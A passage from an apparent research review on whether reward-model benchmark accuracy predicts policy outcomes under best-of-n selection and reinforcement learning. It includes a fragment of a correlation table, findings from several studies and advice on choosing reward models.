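| Lai and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Razin and colleagues, policy's responses | RLOO | 6 | −0.28 | −0.89 to 0.69 |

Accuracy best predicts the results of best-of-n selection, because both depend only on the order of the scores and selection leaves the policy unchanged. CARB's scores predicted best-of-16 results on cultural questions. For reinforcement learning, how well accuracy predicts results depends more on the range of reward models being compared. A benchmark can identify reward models that would damage a policy, such as those trained on flipped labels. It is much worse at ranking good ones, because their accuracies are close and other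 properties, such as lineage and reward variance, have more influence.

How well accuracy predicts the trained model's behavior also depends on the data used to measure it. Among the same nine reward models, accuracy on human votes predicted later human votes, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. The evidence is mixed on whether testing on the policy's own responses improves prediction. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses gave poor results. Wen and colleagues found that using the policy's responses raised the rank correlation slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered it for selection, from 0.75 to 0.64.

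All the policies in these studies have at most 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to the largest models. For a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself. Checking reward variance beforehand takes little compute, since it needs only the scores of several responses to each training prompt. The developer could also do a short training run with each of the last few candidates and test the results separately in every domain that matters. This would reveal problems like the one with RRM-32B, which its accuracy did not show.
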